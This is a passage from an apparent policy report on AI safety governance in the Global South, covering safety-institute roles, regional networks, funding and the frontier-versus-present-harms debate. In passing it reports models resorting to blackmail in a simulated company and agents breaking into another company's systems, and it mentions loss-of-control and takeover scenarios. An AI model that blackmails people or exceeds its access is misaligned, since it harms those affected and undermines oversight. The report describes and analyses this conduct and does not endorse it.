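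No project achieved more than partial independence through control of the design alone. This partly follows from the researchers' definition, which counts the ability to rerun a test as part of independence. A study from Barcelona illustrates their point better. It used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so the need for expensive hardware can't explain why the African partners only collected images.

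The researchers also compared the ten members of the international network, using reports on its three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Singapore and the United Kingdom had documented roles in all three exercises, and the other eight members had them in two. The table groups the members by what they did, and a member can appear in more than one row.

| Recorded role | Institutes, with the number of exercises |
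|---|---|
| Led all or part of an exercise and ran models | Singapore (3), United Kingdom (3), Japan (1), United States (1) |
| Ran models without leading | Australia (2), EU AI Office (1), France (1), South Korea (1) |
| Designed new parts without leading | Australia (2), France (2), Kenya (1), South Korea (1) |
| Took part with no recorded model runs in any exercise | Canada (2), Kenya (2) |

Kenya's role grew during 2025. In February its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and by July they had written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. Canada has no recorded model runs either, so poverty alone can't explain why Kenya has none. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and either may have run models without this being mentioned in a report.

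### Kenya, India and a shared African institute

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in Delhi in February 2026 that his country was the only member of the network from the Global South. That is true unless one counts Singapore, which belongs to the UN's G77 group of developing countries but is richer than most of Europe. Membership has given Kenya some influence, because its fraud tasks brought a regional concern into an international test. According to public information, its institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no computers of its own. Adan and colleagues suggest that each member should lead at least one part of an exercise and get direct access to the models, which would let Kenya repeat a test after the other members had finished.

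India is not a member of the network, which tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute. It is unclear how much India's own institute does. A Hindustan Times opinion piece, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (October 2026), implies that the country still lacks one, though its author may have wanted a stronger body than the existing one. The Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, which mapped institutes from Britain to Brazil, warns that newer institutes in the Global South may have too few resources to copy the older ones.

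African countries could share the cost. Segun and colleagues include an African safety institute in their five-point plan, and the African Union would be an obvious host. If the institute cost $6 million a year and 30 governments split the bill equally, each would pay $200,000 a year. It could test AI systems in Swahili or Hausa once for several countries, but languages spoken in only one small country might wait a long time. It also could not make a health ministry act on its findings unless governments agreed to give it that power.

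### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Research and civil-society organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, partly because many countries are unlikely to have a safety institute soon. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the International Innovation Corps. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists 15 members in all, including Derechos Digitales, Masakhane's language hub and the research lab of Cognizant, an American technology company.

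Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the first year. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), the network will:

- build multilingual benchmarks with Karya, an Indian data organisation, and the Collective Intelligence Project;
- classify AI harms related to gender, so that people can report incidents consistently;
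- support governments in buying AI systems responsibly;
- develop evaluation methods with ITS Rio, starting with effects on jobs;
- examine whether language models and other generative AI tools work for doctors.

The work on gender can build on an African safety hub that the Global Center and the University of Cape Town already run. The hub is collecting examples of such harms with community organisations.

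The network's early output was mostly advocacy and planning. By the end of May, it had made a submission to the UN Dialogue asking for independent evaluation capacity and safety infrastructure suited to local conditions. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), it had also announced a Global South AI Safety Report, due before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. The report will classify harms, identify gaps in existing safety frameworks and track how people in these countries build and use AI. Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate co-chair it. Thigo had suggested such a report at the launch.

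Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, complained at the launch that there were already too many such networks. He mentioned others in Africa, in China and at the UN, and wondered how many the Gates Foundation would want to fund. If each network builds its own small Swahili test, developers can pick the one their model does best on.

### The New Delhi commitments

The day before the launch, the Indian government announced two voluntary promises by AI companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The big picture India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* lists 11 signatories, seven of them North American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere) and four Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket).

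Under one commitment, the companies will publish anonymous, aggregated findings about how people use their systems. The Indian ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, describes these findings as evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation". A company could fully meet this commitment without revealing how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

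The other commitment, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations" (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*), is closer to what campaigners want. But Tech Policy Press warns that evaluation could become a box-ticking exercise. A company might translate one English test into 20 languages, run it once and say it had complied.

A company's signing the commitments does not show that it complies with them. Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, said she looked forward to "making good" on the commitments, while Abhishek Singh, who leads India's AI programme, was still asking how to enable compliance. To judge compliance, outsiders would need each company's test questions and dated results for each language. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI Governance* criticises the summit as a whole for ending without binding commitments.

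### When nobody pays for failure

Amir Banifatemi, who leads responsible AI at Cognizant, told the launch audience, "There is no penalty of not being safe." He argued that companies won't pay enough attention to safety until it affects their costs. His claim about penalties is slightly exaggerated, since Meta has spent years defending itself in Kenyan courts, but companies usually face no penalty when a chatbot gives a bad answer in Chichewa.

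A test can be useful even if failing it carries no penalty. Engineers may fix a fault that is cheap to repair, journalists and lawyers can use a published failure rate as evidence, and careful buyers may choose another product. But if the repair is expensive and the people affected are poor, publishing the result gives the company little reason to act.

Governments can penalize vendors of unsafe AI systems through procurement, often without a new law. Suppose it would cost a vendor $150,000 to make its maternity chatbot safe in Chichewa, and Malawi's health ministry withholds $100,000 of the price until the chatbot passes an independent test. The vendor would save $50,000 by giving up the payment and leaving the chatbot as it is. But people also speak Chichewa in Zambia and Mozambique, where many call it Nyanja. If the health ministries there each withheld $100,000 on the same condition,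 the vendor would stand to lose $300,000, and making the chatbot safe would cost less.

According to Digital Watch, African speakers at another session in Delhi recommended that governments write safety benchmarks and audits into contracts, avoid depending on one supplier, and keep a non-digital alternative. Thigo thought companies want African customers enough to accept better terms. Okolo reported that suppliers bombard African governments with AI products those governments often don't need, so declining to buy may be a ministry's cheapest safety measure.

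Procurement has no effect on the free chatbots that people use on their own phones. A government also has little bargaining power if a foreign loan ties it to one country's suppliers, as with many camera systems. And a contract can't protect people when the buyer causes the harm. Officials in Telangana chose to cancel ration cards based on a computer match, and a police force that wants to find protesters is unlikely to withhold payment for cameras that help it do so.

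In such cases, people need a law that binds the government too. Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as businesses. On 9 October, India's technology minister promised a consultation paper on AI rules within 30 days (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*).

### Can the testers afford to be critical?

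The speakers at the network's launch didn't say who funds it. Microsoft and the Gates Foundation both took part. Crampton described Microsoft's plan to invest $50 billion in infrastructure across the Global South by 2030 as essential for evaluation, so local testers could end up using the company's computers to test its products.

Masakhane's researchers have already worked in a similar position. They tested OpenAI's models on the Uhura benchmark with free credits from OpenAI, and several of their co-authors worked for the company. They published independently, and there is no sign that OpenAI influenced the results. The greater risk is that a team that needs credits again next year has a reason not to embarrass the company that provides them.

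Adan and colleagues consider foundation grants safer than company credits because the evaluator controls the money for the funded period. That is reasonable for a single project, but over ten years, a group that depends on one foundation has to keep pleasing it. The group has a direct conflict of interest if the foundation also paid for the health chatbot it is testing.

The founders have commercial ties too. The Global Center on AI Governance worked with Google on training for Africa's data-protection authorities, which are supposed to regulate companies like Google. Training regulators is useful, and they have few other offers of training, but the Center should disclose its work with Google whenever it evaluates a Google product.

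Aneja also said that India's safety institute would sit on the network's steering committee. This could help findings reach officials who can use them, but it could also make the network reluctant to examine the Indian state. None of the five projects is specifically about welfare software or police surveillance, the areas where governments themselves do much of the harm, though this may only reflect what the partners know best.

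The network could protect itself by taking money from several sources and insisting on a written right to publish. It could also keep its own copies of test questions and results, so another laboratory could repeat the work if a sponsor left. Models that anyone can download offer some protection too, because a company can't take back a copy that a university in Cape Town already has. But testing that copy wouldn't help Malawi's health ministry learn much about a closed chatbot from another developer.

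## Whether the two agendas compete for attention, money and law

Many campaigners suspect that frontier risk gets resources at the expense of present harms. Testing whether a new model can help someone build a weapon takes money, skilled people and an official who will act on the result, as does testing a maternity chatbot in Chichewa. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the headline of a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this complaint: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

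The complaint combines several claims. Warnings about catastrophe may make the public care less about everyday harms or lead officials to neglect them. They may also draw grants away from rights groups, produce laws that don't cover the systems causing those harms, or fill summit agendas. Any of these could be true without the others. Showing displacement requires evidence that present harms get less attention, money or legislation than they would have if nobody had warned of a catastrophe, not just that frontier risk gets more.

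### What headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public attention comes from two political scientists in Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, conducted between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

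In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have, and in the third they rated all three. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data and corrected for results that would look significant by chance among so many tests. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating.

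| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

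\* Not statistically significant after correction.

If the headlines distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. The published figures imply that the true effect in Study 3 was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a serious loss of concern is unlikely. But all the participants in Study 3 were American, while half of those in Study 2 were British, so the two results do not quite rule out that British readers respond differently.

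The experiments have other limits. Five headlines in one sitting may not have the same effect as a year of news coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas an editor who puts one on the front page has less room for the other. Hoes was careful to tell the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post sympathetic to concern about frontier risk, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments cannot support that conclusion about ministers or funders, the people campaigners in the South mostly complain about.

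There appears to be no comparable experiment in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The closest study is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which analysed newspaper coverage in 27 countries, including African and Asian ones, and found harms that are less prominent in risk frameworks and safety benchmarks. It did not include Latin America, and newspaper coverage does not show what readers would stop worrying about. Researchers could repeat the Zurich experiment in Hindi, Portuguese and Swahili, with telephone interviews for people who are not online. They could also ask participants to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of danger, which would force a choice that ratings do not require.

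Existential risk may in any case compete poorly for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, and the message about existential risk was the least likely to mobilise them. Messages about issues closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, raised concern. A union for data workers can therefore campaign on a subject that people respond to, although these respondents may have been thinking of their own jobs rather than those of data labellers in Nairobi.

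### Researchers and officials

AI researchers also worry mostly about things other than existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which only 3% named it as their greatest concern, and it did not make the top ten.

The topics of AI safety papers have changed as well. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), studies of how models work internally fell from 56% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and controlling models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, shrank from 18% to under 1%. Over the same period, fairness stayed at about 40% of AI ethics papers. These are shares within each field, so they don't show whether safety research took conference places or jobs from ethics research. They do suggest that safety research has moved towards the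 chatbots people use, which makes it easier to adapt to Hausa or Bengali than a theory of ideal agents would be.

The two agendas probably compete more for officials' attention than for survey respondents', because a voter can worry about both, while a minister with time for only one AI bill before an election has to choose. In many African governments, though, the main competitor to present harms is development rather than frontier risk. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined AI policies across the continent and found that almost all of them emphasise development. Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal concentrate on adoption and economic opportunity. Kenya's strategy discusses job losses, the power of platforms and "data colonialism", and Nigeria's includes a formal method for assessing risk. Where the policies address safety, they mostly address immediate dangers.

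A rights group in Addis Ababa would therefore gain little at its own ministry if officials in London stopped talking about extinction, because it would still have to argue with people who want more AI as soon as possible. However, the evidence comes from policies and speeches, which may not reflect how officials spend their time.

### Money

The published funding figures cannot show that frontier safety takes money from rights groups, because they measure different things. The largest is the OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among new funding for resilience to AI. But the pledge also covers health research, and it is little guide to what the foundation has paid out so far. Britain's AI Security Institute offered a much smaller sum, £4 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, for projects to protect society's essential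 systems.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes past grants as aimed mainly at technical safety, especially alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. It cites OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British institute's Alignment Project as examples.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development in the Global South, and that about a dozen institutions hold most of this money. It largely pays for building and using AI, and none of these institutions is known to make independent evaluation a binding condition of its grants. The McGovern Foundation has committed $73.5 million to 144 organisations, an average of about $510,000 each, though not all of them work in the South or on rights. No published total covers funding for organising by data workers.

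If development funders set aside 5% of their spending for independent tests, that would provide between $17.5 million and $30 million a year without taking money from frontier safety. Even a small part of this would help African testers, who have had to rely on temporary resources.

Money given to one cause comes at the expense of another only if the donor would otherwise have supported the second. Someone who gives to prevent human extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research, not a Kenyan union. Governments are a better test of whether the two agendas compete, because they can fund both from the same taxes. Britain pays for testing of frontier AI models and has also supported research on responsible AI in the global South. In 2025 it announced it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. That cut is a much greater threat to such research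 than a few million pounds of safety grants.

Both causes receive far less money than the AI industry. The safety report mentions OpenAI's Stargate project, which has pledges of $500 billion for infrastructure over four years. At that rate, Stargate would spend in one or two days what funders spend on AI in development in a year.

Costs can put research on present harms at a disadvantage even if a funder favours neither agenda. *Studying People to Study AI* estimates that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. For $300,000, a funder could get one study of whether nurses follow a chatbot's bad advice or, in principle, 300 papers about the chatbot alone. Anyone who judges a grant programme by the number of papers will prefer to fund the computational ones.

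### What a compute threshold misses

Laws on frontier risk have to identify the few developers they are meant for. California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed testing models above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*.

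Such thresholds do not cover the software that sets Kenya's health premiums. Fitting a linear formula with 43 variables to a survey of 17,000 households takes roughly 100 million operations, which a laptop can do in less than a second. California's threshold is about a billion billion times higher. A threshold low enough to cover the Kenyan formula would also cover many ordinary spreadsheets, so a law meant to protect people from wrong premiums has to apply based on what the software decides.

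The same law can contain both kinds of rule. The EU's AI Act has a compute threshold and a list of high-risk uses, including decisions about welfare, credit and policing. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but three months later the European Commission proposed delaying those for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, mainly because technical standards were late and companies complained about the burden. If this set back the rules on present harms, the cause was concern about competitiveness rather than the other agenda.

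None of these laws would help a family in Nairobi with its health premium. Kenya's parliament would have to do that. PRI, a network of investors, reported after the UN Dialogue in Geneva that demand for better regulation was strong in the Global South, and that speakers described rules as building trust rather than slowing innovation. Copying the wrong law may be more dangerous for these countries than having none. If Zambia's parliament adopted California's thresholds, it would spend months on a law that applied to no Zambian company and to none of the software Zambian ministries buy.

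Northern laws matter more for harms that a foreign company can prevent. The revenue threshold would suit a rule that made frontier developers publish failure rates by language, or accept responsibility for their contractors' workers, because companies above the threshold can afford to comply. The coalitions therefore have a reason to join debates about frontier laws, even though legislators had other dangers in mind.

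### From Bletchley to Delhi

Frontier risk became less central to the AI summits over time, which suggests that it has not steadily displaced other subjects. The Bletchley programme in November 2023 was about frontier models. In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to safety as official aims, though the best-known result was a set of frontier safety commitments from 16 companies.

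France replaced "safety" with "action" in the title of the Paris summit in February 2025 and devoted much of the programme to public-interest AI, jobs and culture. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because he thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced models. A year later, India used "impact" in the title of the Delhi summit and organised it around people, planet and progress.

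This shift gave groups in the South more openings, but much of the new space went to investment and growth. The companies' promises at Delhi were voluntary, and a data worker seeking compensation for trauma was no closer to getting it after that summit than after Bletchley.

Companies are also the stronger rivals for seats at AI summits. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, noted that corporate leaders had seats at that summer's meetings. Civil-society groups have had to organise to get any. Digital-rights organisations in Delhi and Washington set up the project Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) to give civil society more influence at the Indian summit (MAP-AI, 2026). Three months after that summit, Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Calls for Inclusive, Rights-Based AI Governance Ahead of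 UN Global Dialogue* (2026) still described communities in the Global Majority as underrepresented.

Civil society had a prominent place in Geneva in July, where Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications spoke in the segment for governments (Chima (2026), in *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Later that month, China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Tech Policy Press describes as having a Global South vision. It gives governments another forum, but nothing yet suggests that it will include their critics. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, blames the competition between the United States and China for leaving everyone else with little say over how AI is built, tested and governed.

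### The autumn of 2026

Warnings from inside the industry test these claims. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 12 September, Amodei called on companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

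Officials responded quickly. At the start of September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which sponsors of state AI laws asked the frontier companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. On 7 September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that unchecked AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" (Raja (2026), in *UN*). Later that month, world leaders at the UN in New York called for pacing and capacity-building. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against extreme risks, but wanted practical measures.

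Türk's speech can support either side. His office normally deals with documented abuses, but in this speech he warned of the end of humanity. He also complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and asked countries to agree on red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The Global South Alliance had asked for red lines before the Geneva meeting. An official alarmed about AI may be more willing to listen to the campaigners' other demands.

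Jenny Domino, a legal scholar at Harvard, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, saw the focus on imagined catastrophes as a distraction from present harms. In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), they wrote that such catastrophes had dominated the discussion for two weeks, and asked what AI was doing to people and their rights "right now". They argue that the language used to describe risk affects who has to act. If a danger is described as part of a model, the company and its technical experts are responsible for managing it, and questions about rights and compensation become secondary. In their view, even words such as "safeguards" and "mitigations" direct attention to the company's product and away from the person it harmed.

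This account explains well how displacement could happen without anyone intending it, but its evidence is mostly interpretation of two episodes from the summer. It does not count how much coverage present harms received before and after the warnings. "Imagined" is also an odd word for dangers that had partly arrived by then. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

Civil society replied on 2 October with MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*. In it, 80 organisations and experts, most based in the Global Majority, welcomed the growing concern about AI, including among company leaders and staff. They said this concern should "reinforce, rather than displace" attention to harms that others had documented for years, such as the exploitation of data workers, biased results, surveillance and unlawful military uses. They also warned governments not to use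 urgency as a reason to exclude people from decisions.

The signatories prefer several linked initiatives to one comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. The UN's scientific panel and Dialogue would build agreement on a minimum set of issues grounded in human-rights law, and the summits would raise money and check whether governments and companies had kept their promises. Countries that agree on spyware could then go ahead without waiting for agreement on superintelligence, and one powerful government could not block everything at once. But a company facing several overlapping initiatives can put its effort into the weakest of them. The signatories also ask for less than the coalitions' July statement, which calls for a binding treaty on corporations. The Global Network Initiative, which helped to organise the letter and has technology companies among its members, is one of the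 voluntary schemes that the letter recommends.

Other groups used the alarm to demand much more. On 29 September, digital-rights, labour and environmental organisations called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. The call had more than 60 supporters (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*), and the Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda joined it (*MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026). Their conditions for lifting the moratorium include liability for harm along the whole AI value chain. These groups used the frontier warnings to repeat old demands to a larger audience.

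The camps still worked largely apart. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026), Jason Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, compared the MAP-AI letter with the July staff statement and two autumn letters about independent evaluation. He found that all four called for independent oversight and three for shared standards, but that relatively few people had signed more than one. By November, the staff statement had 1,386 signatures and the MAP-AI letter 84. These counts are a poor measure of importance, because only the staff statement was open to thousands of employees in the same few companies, but they do suggest that the two sides differ in their ability to command attention in Washington.

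All this activity gives little reason to think that present harms disappeared from view that autumn, but it does not prove that they received as much attention as before. Testing that would require counting parliamentary questions, news stories and hours of officials' time before and after September, and comparing countries where the warnings were big news with countries where they were not.

### The opposite complaint

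People who work on frontier risk have their own reason to fear that their work will be displaced. An institute that has to cover wages and policing with the same staff has less time for work on loss of control. Testing whether an unreleased model could help with weapons requires rare skills and sometimes secret information, so a labour inspector cannot do it as a side task. A broad agenda also makes it easier for governments to avoid decisions. They can sign a declaration about inclusion and sustainability, as dozens did in Paris, without agreeing to test anything.

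The summits partly support this complaint, since the official agenda broadened with each meeting and governments never agreed on binding rules. But the governments at Bletchley, where the agenda was narrow, didn't agree on any either. Separate staff and budgets for separate dangers would protect specialist work better than fighting over the word "safety".

*Big bang, low bar* makes a different objection to the *Nature* editorial. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious investigation, so a danger being speculative is no reason to stop investigating it. This argument justifies research into frontier risk, but it does not establish how much a country with one AI official and a failing welfare system should spend on such research.

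Calling frontier risk a Northern worry can also harm the South. Segun and colleagues, who write about Africa, consider remote catastrophic dangers as well as immediate ones, and cite a 2024 paper called *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They argue that AI's risks could be more severe for African communities because these communities are already vulnerable and have few resources. A large cyberattack on a mobile-payment network, for example, would hit street traders who have no bank account to fall back on. A minister who dismisses such warnings as foreign may have no plan when one comes true, and his voters would be harmed before anyone in California.

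## Whether the present-harms agenda can take in frontier risk

The MAP-AI signatories hoped that alarm about frontier AI would strengthen work on present harms, which requires addressing both together. Campaigners and researchers have begun to try four ways of doing this: putting the worst systems of each kind on one list of bans, classifying all the risks together, explaining how small harms might grow into a catastrophe, and using the same legal tools against both.

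### Biological weapons on a human-rights list

On 31 July 2026, five civil-society coalitions published joint recommendations from the Geneva meeting in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They included the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global South Alliance and MAP-AI. The coalitions asked the UN Dialogue's co-chairs to name AI systems and uses that governments should prohibit or suspend, such as:

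- biometric mass surveillance;
- social scoring that leads to worse treatment;
- manipulative or deceptive design;
- systems that enable lethal force;
- targeting decisions without meaningful human control;
- systems that meaningfully enhance chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

The last item is a standard frontier risk. The Forum and the Alliance did not include it among the examples in their own statement four weeks earlier.

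The coalitions justify all six items by arguing that no government could defend such systems as lawful, necessary and proportionate under human-rights law. A rights group can therefore oppose AI-assisted weapons without taking a position on human extinction, because a weapon that kills 500 people already violates their right to life. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, a project of the Global Center on AI Governance, would ideally like such red lines to be part of a global convention on AI and human and peoples' rights.

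But the list mixes uses with capabilities. Campaigners can often find out whether a city scans faces in the street, but specialists have to test whether a model helps people make a weapon, preferably before release, and decide how much help is too much. Suppose 2% of untrained people could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 3% could do it with a chatbot. A regulator cannot use human-rights law to decide whether one extra success per 100 people is "meaningful". A biosecurity expert might well think it is, since a single success could be enough, but the same knowledge may help a vaccine researcher in Dakar. Governments would need the specialised and partly secret testing that safety institutes do to enforce this item, so the coalitions would depend on institutes whose priorities they criticise.

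### African cases in the official categories

Segun and colleagues tried to connect the two agendas by classifying their risks together. They began with the broad definition described earlier, which covers risks from socioeconomic to existential but applies only to frontier models. Their own paper uses a looser definition, which treats AI safety as a "socio-technical discourse" about significant threats from AI systems to the security of humanity and the environment. This definition could include a badly designed welfare program if it posed a serious enough threat.

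They sorted African cases into three categories from the first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025. They put activists' fears about facial-recognition cameras in Bulawayo under malicious use, along with scammers in Ghana who imitate a victim's relatives to get mobile money. Malfunctions include biased loan decisions and diagnostic software that stops working in a power cut. Systemic risks include lost call-centre jobs and the discarded electronics that end up at a dump in Accra. An official in London who knows these categories can see where an African problem belongs.

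Frontier risks receive much less attention. The 2025 report discussed biological and chemical attacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Segun and colleagues have no heading for biological or chemical weapons. They place "loss of control" under malicious use, where they discuss drones, mercenaries and armed groups that might capture AI-enabled weapons. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which models resorted to blackmail in a simulated company, but only in a passage about unreliable tutoring software.

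According to the paper, only 11 of the 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. A country counted if it had even one government framework, one government action or one initiative from outside government. Only Kenya had all three. The index's researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, the month the debate at Bletchley began, so the figure cannot show how governments responded to that debate.

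Segun and colleagues propose five measures:

- a policy approach based on the human rights of the most vulnerable people;
- an African AI safety institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.

The early-warning system would look for deepfakes and incitement in languages such as Oromo, and the forum would bargain with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. The institute is the part that would mainly address frontier risk. It would test African models and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models too.

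The paper's 25 authors include people who focus on present harms and people who focus on frontier risk. Many work at the Global Center on AI Governance or Research ICT Africa, which are known for their work on rights and inequality. Others are closer to frontier safety, such as Joanna Wiaterek of the Equiano Institute and Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program. Abungu covers both fields. LawAI's short profile *Cecil Abungu* lists his recent subjects as liability for highly capable AI, the Global South's role in governing catastrophic risk, and algorithmic discrimination.

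### Africans who start from frontier risk

ILINA helps Africans enter research on existential risk from AI, partly because its researchers expect a catastrophe to hit poorer countries hardest. In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it asked donors to fund a $12,000 stipend for each junior fellow. Another appeal, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, presents Cape Town as a cheaper alternative to British and American research centres and as an option for people who face restrictive visa rules. It estimates a cost of about $20,500 per fellow and names ILINA and the Global Center as partners.

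The field is still small. Manifund's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance* claims that no African institution has frontier safety as its primary mandate. The applicants wanted money to found one, and ILINA is nearly a counterexample. Elsewhere the work is mixed, as in the programme described in the University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus*, which combines studies of gender-based violence involving AI with methods for attacking African-trained models to find their weaknesses.

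*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply frontier methods to African conditions. One co-author, Okolo, had complained in the Brookings series that abstract future scenarios dominated the discussion. Ireri and colleagues want to prevent sudden mass harm, as the frontier companies do, but object to how those companies measure it. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but about 150% of Kenya's, so they propose a threshold that depends on the size of the economy.

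| Whose definition | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic loss | Loss as a share of Kenya's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 150% for $200 billion |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 0.8% |
| New York's RAISE Act | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | 0.8% |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of the country's output | 5%, or $6.5 billion |

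The proposal sets a much lower loss threshold for African economies than the companies do. Its threshold is lower than those in the two state laws only for countries with annual output below $20 billion. In São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, a loss of about $40 million would meet it. In Kenya, a loss of $2 billion would exceed California's threshold but not the proposal's.

Some failures that campaigners would call present harms could reach the threshold. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If each clinic saw 50 patients a day, and errors as ordinary as a bad translation led nurses to follow AI advice that seriously injured one patient in 1,000, there would be 50 injuries a day and 3,000 in 60 days.

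But Ireri and colleagues also require that the harm arise suddenly and would not have happened without frontier AI. They would class 1,000 deaths spread over ten years as a "societal impact", which needs other methods. Telangana's cancelled ration cards would not qualify either. The researchers defend these strict criteria as a way to concentrate resources where the danger is greatest. Their work brings African conditions into frontier research but leaves out most of the present-harms agenda.

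### How small harms could add up

Slow harms are central to the theory in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She adds this to the path most writers on existential risk imagine, a decisive event such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Unlike Orembo, she keeps the usual meaning of "existential", which is extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and changes only the account of how it could happen.

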